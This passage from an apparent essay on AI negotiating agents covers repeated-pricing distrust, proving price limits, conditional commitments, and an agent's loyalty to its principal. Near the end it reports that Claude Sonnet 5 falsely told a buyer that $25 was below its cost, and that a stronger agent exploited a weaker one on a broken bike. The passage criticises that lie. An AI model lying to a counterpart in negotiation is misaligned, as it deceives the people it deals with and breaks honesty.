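up to a maximum, and the buyer then demands an extra gain of χ times the new distrust before accepting. With Xie's main settings (ρ = 0.74, γ = 0.48 and χ = 0.52), adding one dollar to a single price makes the buyer demand 25 cents more in the next round and 18 cents more in the round after. If the seller adds a dollar every time, the extra demand approaches 96 cents. The two agents' policies start with $1.20 to spare, so the higher price and the growing distrust together more than use it up. Trade then happens only when the buyer's agent has a sufficiently higher estimate of the product's worth than the seller's agent.

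Xie calls the result an extraction–learning trap. High prices reduce trade, less trade provides less information, and the remaining disagreement about the product's worth reduces trade further. A seller that looks ahead therefore charges less at first than one that maximizes immediate profit. This holds only where better information increases trade, because when the agents' demands are incompatible, better information makes refusal more certain.

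These results are calculations, not observations of real buyers. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester in which prices that seemed unfair reduced later demand. The experiment supports the direction of the assumed effect but not its size or the formula. The argument also gives the seller no reason for restraint towards someone whom it will never meet again and who cannot warn others.

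### Proving a limit

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that neither side can verify the other's value. Suppose a seller who would accept no less than $40 and a buyer who would pay no more than $70 could prove those limits to a program that sets the price halfway between them. They would trade at $55. If every pair used this program, every worthwhile trade would go through, and in the standard example each side would expect to gain $8.33 per meeting, compared with $7.03 in the split-the-difference auction.

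Such a program would reveal each party's limit to the other, even if it showed them only the price. The seller, whose limit is $40, can work out from a price of $55 that the buyer's limit was $70. A price drawn at random between the two limits would reveal less and still divide the gains equally on average, but one side could do much better than the other in a particular trade.

Without a program that fixes the division in advance, proof can hurt the side that provides it. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies a seller with no costs and a buyer who may disclose evidence before the seller names a price. The results below are for a buyer whose value is uniformly distributed between $0 and $100.

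| What the buyer can prove | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the price is $50 | $25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Exact value, and only buyers below $50 prove it | $37.50 | $12.50 | $50 |
| Exact value, and the seller takes silence to mean $100 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| A range that contains the value | $33.33 | $16.67 | $50 |

A buyer who proves an exact value pays that amount and gains nothing. In the second row, buyers below $50 lose nothing by disclosing, because they would not have bought at $50 anyway. In the third row, the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent is hiding a high value and asks $100, so silence doesn't protect buyers and they might as well disclose. Ali and colleagues prove that if buyers can only prove their exact value or stay silent, no buyer does better than without disclosure. Silence is less damaging when the seller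 can't be sure the buyer has proof, or when proof is costly.

Letting buyers prove that their value lies within a range can help both sides. Buyers who value the item above $50 prove only that they are in the top half. Those with values between $25 and $50 prove that range, those between $12.50 and $25 prove theirs, and so on. The seller's most profitable price for each group is the bottom of its range, so everyone buys and almost everyone keeps some of the gain. Buyers also keep some privacy. When several sellers compete, even all-or-nothing proof can help, because a buyer who is almost indifferent between two sellers can prove it and get a lower price.

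*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of relationships in which a party that learns the other's private information will set terms that leave the other no surplus. Disclosure can achieve the same results as an intermediary that chooses what the parties learn, but in some equilibria the side with evidence does worse than if it had none.

An agent could protect its principal by disclosing conditionally, for example by proving its principal's limit only to a program that will prove its own and is bound to split the difference. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study commitments of this kind and give conditions under which they lead to efficient outcomes without a mediator. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that this is difficult in practice because the agents must reveal their commitment strategies or source code to each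 other. If an agent's code contains its principal's limit, inspecting the code would reveal the limit that the conditions were meant to protect.

### Loyalty to the principal and consideration for the counterpart

An intermediary may owe both sides a fair share, but a seller's agent works for the seller. In the standard example, an agent that accepts a neutral price of $50 instead of naming the most profitable one costs the seller an average of $2.08 per meeting, and the buyer gains the same amount. Someone who hires an agent to get a good price can fairly object if it gives that money away. The buyer can refuse the price or hire an agent too, and if only one side's agent shows restraint, the other side's agent can take advantage of it.

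The first reason to respect a counterpart's private value is that the two sides may not have equally good agents. In Anthropic's experiment, a stronger selling agent added $27 to the price of a broken bike. Hammond and colleagues list inequality between agents and compounding losses of privacy among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems. They also note that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. An agent that remembers buyers' answers across millions of negotiations can leave buyers with few places to keep their limits private, whereas a human seller who remembers one buyer's answers has little effect on a market.

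An agent's loyalty to its principal conflicts less with honesty than with generosity. A principal has no right to lie in a sale and doesn't gain that right by hiring an agent. Honesty can also be profitable, since a seller may earn more by credibly promising not to use a repeat buyer's answers than by using them. Loyalty doesn't require an agent to lie to protect the principal's limit. When Claude Sonnet 5 falsely told a buyer that $25 was below its cost, it could have declined the offer and asked for more instead.

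Deciding how much of the gain to leave the counterpart is harder, because the money belongs to the principal. An even split may suit an owner who hopes to sell to the same shop for years, but not one selling a single bike to pay the rent. The agent should therefore ask the principal before deciding on a split.
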